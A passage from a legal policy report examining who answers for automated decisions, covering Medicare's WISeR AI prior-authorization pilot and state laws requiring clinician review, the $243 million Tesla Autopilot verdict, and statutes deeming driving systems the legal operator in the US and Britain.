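GAO also found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, although CMS's parent department had argued that the notice announcing the pilot was only guidance. The finding let Democrats force a Senate vote on repeal, which they lost in July, 46 to 50, along party lines.

Republicans are less united than that vote suggests. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR. The bill stalled, and a stopgap law has kept the pilot running. According to Hanson, that law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and treatments. EFF's records include a 2025 planning document that discusses including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A delay of weeks in those services could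 do much more harm than it does to a knee patient.

### Laws that keep the refusal with a clinician

WISeR's rule that a clinician must review each refusal resembles an older rule for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. When a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, federal regulations require review by "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" with expertise suited to the case.

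In February 2024, CMS explained that under its rules a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end her care on the prediction alone. UnitedHealth is accused of doing something very close to this. CMS can enforce the rules by fining a plan, suspending its enrollment or ending its contract. A patient can appeal a refusal but cannot sue for a breach of the regulations, and in the Minnesota case, most of the state-law claims failed because such federal standards exist.

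The best-known state law is California's SB 1120, which its sponsors called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. It took effect in January 2025. Under the law, AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

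California's Department of Managed Health Care enforces SB 1120 for most health plans, and its Department of Insurance does so for the rest. Health plans can face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a willful violation is a crime. SB 1120 gives patients no new right to sue, though an older California statute lets them sue a health plan whose failure to use ordinary care in approving treatment causes substantial harm. But in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal benefits law preempts similar claims by members of employer plans, so they can recover little beyond the cost of the refused treatment.

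Other states passed their own versions in 2025, two of which took effect in 2026.

| State law | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; insurers report whether they used AI in refusals |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
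| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent judgment |

In all four states, the insurance regulator enforces the law with the fines and orders it already uses against insurers, and none of the laws creates a new right to sue.

These laws also leave out many people. They don't apply to traditional Medicare, federal standards override them in Medicare Advantage, and they mostly can't regulate employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, whose plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. Texas, which is part of the WISeR pilot, bars automated systems from making any part of a denial under an ordinary insurance policy, but this protection doesn't extend to Texans on traditional Medicare.

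### Ten seconds with a prepared file

Suppose software reads a 60-page file, misses the physical therapy notes on page 41, and drafts a refusal because it found no record that the patient tried therapy. A doctor reads the summary and approves the refusal in ten seconds.

Whether the doctor made the decision depends on how each law is worded. She probably did enough under Nebraska's rule, since the insurer can say that the algorithm was not the sole basis for the refusal. WISeR and Medicare Advantage require a review, and an insurer could argue that reading a summary is one. California's law is harder to satisfy because the doctor has to consider the patient's history, which she never opened. Arizona's law also seems harder to satisfy because it requires independent judgment. Texas has the strictest wording, but even there the insurer could argue that the software only prepared the file and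 that the doctor alone decided to refuse.

Insurers say that software sorts cases and people decide them. UnitedHealth says this of nH Predict, and Cigna defended its batch denials as a way to pay routine claims faster. The argument has some merit. Medicare's national policy doesn't cover washing out an arthritic knee as a standalone treatment, so a doctor can correctly refuse that request in a few seconds. A minimum review time would waste her effort on such cases. CMS adds that the software is mainly meant to approve requests quickly, which leaves clinicians more time for the doubtful ones.

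Critics reply that a reviewer who starts from a drafted refusal is likely to accept it, and EFF cites research that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. The American Medical Association also warned CMS that paying companies by the volume of denied services creates a "clear risk" that they will refuse necessary care. In WISeR, the two problems compound each other because the software can supply a plausible reason to refuse and the clinician works for a company that profits if she agrees.

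I find the critics more persuasive on the hard cases, and thorough review would not cost much.

The 20,000 refusals that two companies issued in three months average a little over 300 per working day. At 15 minutes each, about ten full-time clinicians could have reviewed them all. Staffing lists and logs of how long each reviewer kept a file open would therefore reveal a good deal about whether clinicians actually reviewed the cases. California's and Texas's regulators can inspect insurers' systems and could ask for these records, and CMS can audit the WISeR companies. The woman with the fractured vertebra can't demand the records unless she has a claim that a court will hear.

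## The Tesla Autopilot verdict

Driving also requires a license, and millions of drivers now share the task with software. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds at fault for a woman's death and Tesla, which made his car and its software, one-third at fault. Tesla still owes $243 million unless its appeal succeeds.

### Who drives at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

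| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and steps in when needed |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does the whole task under set conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing, while those conditions last |
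| 5 | Does the whole task everywhere | Nothing |

The levels describe how the maker has divided the work between the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. A car may go for hours without a mistake and still be Level 2, because its maker designed it for a supervising human. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system that combined cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla stopped building Autopilot into its cars in January 2026, and the package it now sells, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also Level 2.

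Traffic laws put duties on the person who operates the vehicle, and a driver who turns on cruise control still has them. If the car runs a stop sign, the police can ticket her. The state laws that treat an automated system as the driver apply to higher levels of automation. In the Miami case, neither side disputed that the operator of a Level 2 car is responsible for what it does, as Judge Beth Bloom noted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

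*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for encouraging people to blame operators even for crashes they had little chance of preventing. The driver in the Miami case, however, had a very good chance of preventing the crash.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee worked in Boca Raton, Florida, and lived about 100 miles away in Key Largo. On April 25, 2019, he was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-shaped intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot would not go faster than 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. The display warned him that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

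McGee was on the phone trying to book a flight with American Airlines, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her, was severely injured.

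McGee admitted his part to the police at once: "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm about any of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the impact.

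### The case against the car

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued McGee separately, and he settled for an undisclosed sum. They brought product liability claims against Tesla. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because of where it could be used, how it monitored drivers and what Tesla had led people to believe about it.

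Tesla instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them turn it on anywhere, including Card Sound Road. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended that car makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. According to the plaintiffs, General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system.

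Autopilot monitored a driver's attention mainly by sensing his hands on the wheel. If he ignored enough warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot until he stopped, shifted into park and drove off again. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He'd already had one on the day of the crash and was one chime away from another. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that Tesla could have prevented the crash by locking drivers out for a week after three forced shutdowns.

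The plaintiffs cited a 2016 Tesla commercial that showed a car driving itself, with the message "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety." McGee probably never heard this prediction, and he testified that Musk's claims had no effect on his decision to buy the car. But he did think of Autopilot as a copilot that would "avoid crashes."

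There is little evidence on how many drivers the name Autopilot misled. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Even a small share of a large fleet is many people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later found the name misleading. It also concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving while doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla responded with a recall in 2023 but did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

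### Tesla's defense

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said he knew that Autopilot did not stop at signs, had his foot on the accelerator, and had never read the manual, which warned about both. Tesla also argued that no car on the market in 2019 would have stopped for a vehicle parked sideways beyond the end of the road.

The plaintiffs' experts conceded that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, that people reach for phones in every kind of car, and that McGee might have done so without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

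Judge Bloom sent the case to a jury anyway in June 2025. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but kept those over design and warnings. She reasoned that a crash can have more than one legal cause, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. He might have seen himself as a captain, responsible for the voyage but trusting his copilot to step in. She also held that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

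### The missing crash data

When a Tesla crashes, its computer sends the company a file of sensor data called a snapshot, which Tesla can turn into a video of what the car detected. The plaintiffs asked for this data in May 2023, and Tesla answered that it had never received a snapshot from McGee's car.

The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot. They also discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so the company had held the file on its servers since then.

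The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the file and of persuading a police investigator not to ask for it. They wanted Judge Bloom to declare that they had won. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) found Tesla negligent but did not find that it had hidden the data on purpose. It ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

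The file showed that the car had detected the Tahoe, and Moore relied on it for his opinion that an alarm or automatic braking would have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. Without the file, the jury would have heard mostly about the driver dropping his phone.

### How a one-third share became $243 million

The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Angulo's share was $70 million, which leaves $59 million for Benavides Leon's estate.

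The jurors assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share of such damages, so Tesla owed 33 percent of $129 million, or $42.6 million. McGee's share came to $86.4 million, but he was not a defendant in this case, and his earlier settlement is all the plaintiffs will get from him.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and are not reduced for anyone else's fault. This brought Tesla's total to $242.6 million. The law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman, which wrote about the case from the defense side, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot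 Crash*.

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to reduce it. Its arguments lead to very different sums:

| If the court accepted | Tesla would pay about |
|---|---|
| The jury's award | $243 million |
| A cap on punitive damages of three times Tesla's own compensatory share | $170 million |
| Punitive damages no larger than that share | $85 million |
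| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| No punitive damages, and total losses cut to $69 million | $23 million |

The cap in the second row is disputed. Tesla says Florida law imposes it and that both sides also agreed to it before the trial. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs read that agreement as setting the cap at three times all the compensatory damages. That would be $387 million, so it would not reduce the award.

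Against the punitive award (fourth row), Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot death. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases is materially identical. This is probably its best argument on the award, since a federal court hearing such a case must apply Florida law.

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the full award and wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-times cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

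### Later cases, and drivers who sue

Tesla has since settled several cases before they reached a jury. One arose from a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck blocking lanes at an earlier accident. The driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, died, and his brother was seriously hurt. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let the family's fraud claim go forward. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). It had settled a suit in June over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving.

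Tesla can still succeed by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury heard that the driver had been drinking and found Tesla not at fault. The facts may also favor the company in a newer Texas case, in which a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

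The Miami plaintiffs also had an advantage because they were bystanders, while most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, someone who is mainly to blame for an accident cannot recover anything from the others involved. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have collected nothing under these rules.

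Suppose McGee had been the one injured, with losses of $10 million and Tesla again 33 percent at fault. California lets a plaintiff who is mostly at fault recover the share of losses attributed to others, so Tesla would owe him $3.3 million in compensation. In most states, Tesla would owe him nothing because he was mostly at fault.

Jurors may also tend to blame the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault between people and AI systems, cites research by Edmond Awad and colleagues, who found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. In states with a cutoff, a modest bias like this could decide whether an injured driver gets any money.

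### Should a maker pay for a driver's misuse?

Tesla told the court that car makers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." It argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others, and that companies will hold back features that save lives if juries punish them for what those few do. This argument has some force, because a company gets no payment from the strangers its software saves but can face a huge verdict over one it fails to save.

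The plaintiffs replied that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee, and McGee's was easy to foresee because his car had recorded it 23 times. The changes they wanted would also have kept most of Autopilot's benefits, since an attentive highway driver would hardly have noticed a week-long lockout for repeat offenders or a block on using the system on country roads.

Causation is the weakest part of their reply. Nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, but it seems less likely, because a driver who looks away in a car that doesn't steer itself soon drifts out of the lane. The jury only had to find that the defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, and assigning Tesla one-third of the fault was moderate given how difficult the question is.

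The $200 million in punitive damages is harder to defend. It is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and the judge had found no deliberate concealment of the crash data. An appeals court could cut it sharply and still accept that makers share responsibility for misuse they could have designed their products to prevent.

### Who answered for the crash

McGee was legally the driver, and Florida could have suspended his driver's license, but Autopilot had no license to suspend. NHTSA could seek fines or press Tesla to recall the software, but it does not compensate victims.

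The victims could sue both McGee and Tesla. McGee had already admitted to careless driving, which was all they had to show against him. To win against Tesla, they needed expert witnesses and proof that Autopilot had a defect that contributed to the crash, and the verdict came more than four years after they filed the suit. But victims can collect only what a defendant can pay, and few drivers have $86 million or insurance for anything close to it. If Autopilot had not been legally defective, the victims would have been left with McGee's settlement.

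Tesla received the crash data automatically and knew how to read it, but told the plaintiffs it didn't have the data. They proved otherwise only because the police had kept the car's computers for five years and the plaintiffs' experts could extract the file. A family whose wrecked car had been scrapped would have had to accept Tesla's denial.

The problem came up again in another Florida lawsuit over a death, where a judge sanctioned Tesla after finding that it had thousands of pages of records it should have handed over. Electrek reports that four days before the sanctions hearing, Tesla's lawyers delivered about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless."

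## Laws that treat the automated driving system as the driver

George McGee was legally the driver in the Miami case because Autopilot is a Level 2 system. From Level 3 upward, nobody in the car has to watch the road while the software is driving. Traffic law still assigns duties to a driver, so lawmakers have had to decide who that is.

### A federal letter about the word "driver"

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, how its standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The standards define the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system," and Google's car had no such occupant. NHTSA agreed in its reply, *Interpretation ID* (2016), to read "driver" as the self-driving system. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving."

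NHTSA's interpretation solved less than Google had hoped. Controls that the driver must be able to reach now only had to be operable by the software, but NHTSA had no way to test whether they were. The brake standard requires a foot control, which software can't use, so the agency concluded that it would have to rewrite that rule or grant Google an exemption. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reports that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met federal standards.

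The letter covered only how Google could certify the design it had described. States decide who gets a ticket and, for the most part, who can be sued after a crash.

### How a deeming clause works

Traffic codes forbid drivers to run stop signs, but an empty robotaxi has no human driver. Under a deeming clause, police and courts treat the software as the driver, or "operator," for certain purposes. A violation is then attributed to the software rather than to any passenger. Because software can't pay a fine, the legislature also needs to name a person or company to receive the ticket.

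Florida has taken only the first of these steps. Until a 2019 law changed the rule, the operator was the person who caused the technology to engage, under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016). The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) now provides that the engaged system "shall be deemed to be the operator," whether or not anyone is in the car. It does not specify who would receive a ticket. The clause applies only to the traffic chapter, and not where "the context otherwise requires," so a judge in an injury case may not have to follow it. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous car.

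Under Texas's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, the automated driving system is the operator, but the ticket goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds a state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially. The state's 2017 law had treated the system's owner as the operator, solely for traffic purposes. Texas police now have conflicting guidance, because the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *SB 2807 LE Handout* describes the operator as whoever causes the system to engage. An officer would probably still send a robotaxi's ticket to the right company.

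According to FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 55. Motor and Other Vehicles § 55-30-106* (2024), Tennessee counts the automated driving system as the driver only when it is "operated reasonably and in compliance with manufacturer instructions and warnings." A 2026 law lets police mail a ticket to the vehicle's registered owner within 20 business days. NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law* reports that Waymo, which runs robotaxis in Nashville, said it was proud to have worked on the bill.

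| State | Who counts as the operator | Who receives the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The system | The deeming section names nobody |
| Texas | The system | The vehicle's owner or the authorized company |
| Tennessee | The system, if used as the maker instructs | The registered owner |
| California | The person in the driver's seat, or whoever engaged the technology | The manufacturer, as a notice without a fine |

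These clauses do much less to settle who compensates an injured person. Tennessee's statute leaves liability to product liability and other existing law. It also makes the system the driver when a court decides whether the car's owner is liable, so an owner who was not driving can deny carelessness, but the victim can't sue the software instead. That may matter little with a robotaxi, because the company that runs the service usually develops the software too. With a privately owned car, the victim might be left with only a claim against the maker, which is harder to prove than a claim against a careless driver.

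A 2025 Texas bill would make the system's manufacturer the operator for determining liability in a collision, but S.B. 2807 contains no such rule. Michigan has gone further for fleets of automated vehicles. The Michigan Legislature's *Participation of motor vehicle manufacturer in SAVE project* lets car makers run these fleets within areas they choose, but in return they must accept liability whenever the software is at fault for an incident, subject to the state's no-fault insurance law. The section doesn't define when software is at fault. A court could ask whether a careful human would have avoided the crash or whether the system had a defect, and the two tests might give different results.

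### A traffic ticket with nobody to fine

California has kept a human or company in the operator's role. LegalFix's *Section 38750* defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage." For a robotaxi, this presumably means the company, although a passenger who taps a button to start the ride comes close to meeting the definition.

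Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains the procedure in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer may tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the incident as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

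The notice records the alleged violation, its time and place, and the license plate. The statute sets no fine. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law, 2025), a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest the notice. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026).

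A fine may make a human driver more careful, but a robotaxi company would hardly notice a few hundred dollars, so California loses little by not imposing fines. The notices are more useful as evidence of a pattern. If 40 cars make the same illegal turn in a month, the DMV can see that the software has a problem, whereas 40 human drivers would each have made their own mistake. This works only if officers write notices even though they lead to no fine or court date.

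The rules may also face challenges in court. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that federal law could preempt some of the accompanying design requirements, such as an indicator showing that the system is on. The Teamsters union in California has promised legal action.

### Barring Waymo from the freeway

In November 2026, California used its power over permits to ban Waymo from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found that the company's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

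The California DMV's ban on Waymo freeway driving took effect on November 11, and the department announced it six days later. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

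The DMV's order restricting Waymo's cars to certain roads is the closest thing to a driver's license suspension that the state has imposed on Waymo. A court or agency can similarly restrict a human driver to certain trips. The order also covered cars that had never entered a construction zone, which is reasonable because they all run the same software.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the current rules, lets the department impose such a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard." The company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To end the restriction, the company submits data showing how it fixed the problem.

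The DMV had good reason to act even though, as Waymo points out, nobody was hurt and no cars collided near the Highway 101 construction site. Road crews work on foot inside those closures, and a regulator shouldn't have to wait until a car hits one of them.

This would have been harder in Texas. The state's department can restrict an authorization only if a vehicle's operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, and it must first give the company time to correct the problem. If the company demands a hearing and the state doesn't hold one within 60 days, the authorization returns automatically. Driverless Waymo cars are off Austin's freeways because the company chose to pause.

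In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

### Britain's authorized company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives, rather than redefining "driver." A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity," a company, usually the car's maker or the software's developer, that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The company must show that it is of good repute and has enough money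 to meet its obligations. The government can fine it, order it to fix faults or compensate people, and suspend or withdraw the authorization.

Some authorized cars will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge." While the system is driving, she commits no offense arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. She still has a driver's other duties, including keeping the car insured and roadworthy, and she must be fit to drive. A car that needs nobody in the driving seat must have a licensed operator, a company that oversees the journey.

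Compensation comes under an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person, who doesn't have to prove carelessness or a software defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. This moves the expensive argument about defects to two companies that can afford it. The weakness is that an insurer may decide that suing a car maker costs more than the claim is worth, and spread the loss over all its customers' premiums.

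The Act protects a driver only once the government has authorized the car. Until then, the person at the wheel of a private car in Britain remains its driver, whatever the maker calls the driving system. The Act became law in May 2024, but ministers have to write most of the detailed rules first, and they planned to have the full regulatory system running in the second half of 2027. In 2025 they announced that small passenger pilots without a safety driver could begin earlier, from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

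### What Mercedes has promised

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system sold in the United States. The American version could drive the car on certain freeways in heavy traffic at up to 40 mph, and the person in the driver's seat could watch a film as long as she was ready to take over.

From 2022, Mercedes representatives told journalists that the company would take responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was driving. News reports often shortened this to a promise that Mercedes would pay for any crash. The company later described its responsibility more narrowly, tying it to a malfunction of the system and expecting the user to have met her own duties, including taking over when asked.

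That is close to what product liability law already requires of a manufacturer. The promise probably still has some value, because Mercedes would find it awkward to blame a customer for watching a film after saying this in public. But a victim in another car has no contract with Mercedes, and she would still have to prove a defect if the company disputed one, despite its remark to a reporter. Mercedes also can't change who receives a traffic ticket, because that depends on state law. The promise now matters for few cars, because Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it updated in early 2026.

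### One rear-end crash under four regimes

A woman stops at a red light, and the car behind her hits hers at 25 mph without braking. Her medical bills and lost wages total $100,000. The legal outcome depends on which car hit hers and where the crash happened.

| | Level 2 car in Florida | Robotaxi in Texas | Robotaxi in California | Authorized private car in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in law | The human driver | The system | Whoever engaged the technology | The authorized company answers for the driving |
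| Penalty for the driving | Ticket to the driver | Ticket to the authorized company | Notice to the manufacturer | Sanctions on the authorized company |
| What she must prove | The driver's carelessness | The company's negligence or a defect | The company's negligence or a defect | That the car caused the crash while driving itself |
| Who pays her | The driver's insurer | The company or its insurer | The company or its insurer | The car's insurer, which can then pursue the maker |

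In Florida, a woman hit from behind has an easy case against the driver, because the law presumes that the rear driver was careless. Suppose she lost $100,000 and the jury would assign 20 percent of the fault to the car's maker. She could collect $80,000 from the driver, but to get the other $20,000 she would have to prove a design defect, and the engineers she would need as witnesses could cost more than that. The Miami families could justify the expense because they had lost far more. In an ordinary crash, the maker of a Level 2 system will usually pay nothing.

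The Texas robotaxi company can't blame a driver. It could argue that it tested the software carefully and that one crash doesn't prove a defect, but a car stopped at a red light is among the easiest things for software to avoid. Most companies would settle. Texas also requires the robotaxi to carry the same insurance as ride-hailing drivers, so the injured person probably won't have to seek payment from an uninsured defendant.

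Her claim would be much the same in California, but the evidence would be better. The car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The victims in Miami had to recover such data from a wrecked car after Tesla told them it had none. The California rule doesn't give her direct access to the data, so she may still have to sue to see it. The manufacturer must also have shown the DMV that it can pay judgments.

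The British victim has the simplest claim, but she would still have to show that the system was driving, using records held by the company. The Act lets ministers require authorized companies to collect and share data, so her ability to do so depends on rules that ministers are still writing.

### Ten seconds to take over

A Level 3 car returns control to a person who may not have looked at the road for half an hour. Drive Pilot gave its user about ten seconds to take over, and a car at 40 mph travels almost 590 feet in that time. If the user didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop.

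Suppose the car asks her to take over, and four seconds later she grabs the wheel and swerves into a motorcyclist. A court that looked only at who was in control at the moment of impact would hold her responsible, even though she had only four seconds to understand the road. Autopilot shut itself off just 1.65 seconds before the Miami crash, but this didn't change who was legally the driver because the car was Level 2. At Level 3, a shutdown like that could make the passenger the legal driver moments before a crash, and so leave them to blame for it.

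The British Act deals with part of this problem. The system must give the user enough time to prepare to take control, drive safely in the meantime, and cope safely if she doesn't respond. She keeps her immunity until that period ends or she takes control, whichever comes first. After that she is an ordinary driver, so a court would still have to decide the hard case of the swerve after four seconds.

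American states disagree even about who drives a Level 3 car before any handover:

- In Tennessee, the person in the seat is the driver throughout. The Tennessee Code's *Tenn. Code § 55-30-102* covers only "high or full automation," which leaves out Level 3, and at every other level the Tennessee Code's *Tenn. Code § 55-30-108* holds the driver to ordinary law.
- In Texas, the system is the operator, but the rule on where to send the ticket covers only cars capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds, the law names an offender that can't pay and no substitute.
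- In California, the person in the driver's seat is the operator, while the DMV's rules describe her as a "fallback-ready user" who must respond to requests and to evident failures.

Someone who took a Level 3 car from Texas to Tennessee would become responsible for its driving at some point on the way, without doing anything differently. The maker could warn her on the screen, but these statutes don't require it to.

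### Owners who skip maintenance

A robotaxi company maintains its own cars, but a private owner may drive for months with a cracked sensor or an uninstalled update. If such a car hits someone, the maker will blame the owner, and the owner will reply that the car should not have been able to drive itself in that condition.

Tennessee's condition seems to favor the manufacturer. An owner who ignored the instructions can't rely on the clause that makes the system the driver, but the statute doesn't specify who the driver is instead. It could be the owner, who may have been at home, or a friend who had borrowed the car and knew nothing about the sensor. In a related situation, the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles* makes a manufacturer immune from liability for modifications that others make without its consent. An owner who neglects the car hasn't modified it, so the immunity may not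 apply.

California puts more of the burden on the manufacturer, which must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the owner has installed available safety updates. This rule is sensible because the company can enforce it remotely, without relying on the owner to remember the updates. But it covers only software. For a damaged sensor, the manufacturer has to explain to the owner how the system will behave and how to get the sensor repaired.

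In Britain, the insurer pays the victim even if the owner failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. In that case, the insurer may refuse to cover the owner's own injuries and can try to recover from him what it paid to others.

### After a death

The state can prosecute a careless human driver who kills someone, but it can't imprison software. If the law deems the automated system the operator, there may be no person who committed the driving offense. Many American states allow homicide charges against companies, but prosecutors usually have to tie the death to recklessness or criminal negligence by people in the company. That is hard to show when hundreds of engineers worked on the software and it drove safely for millions of miles.

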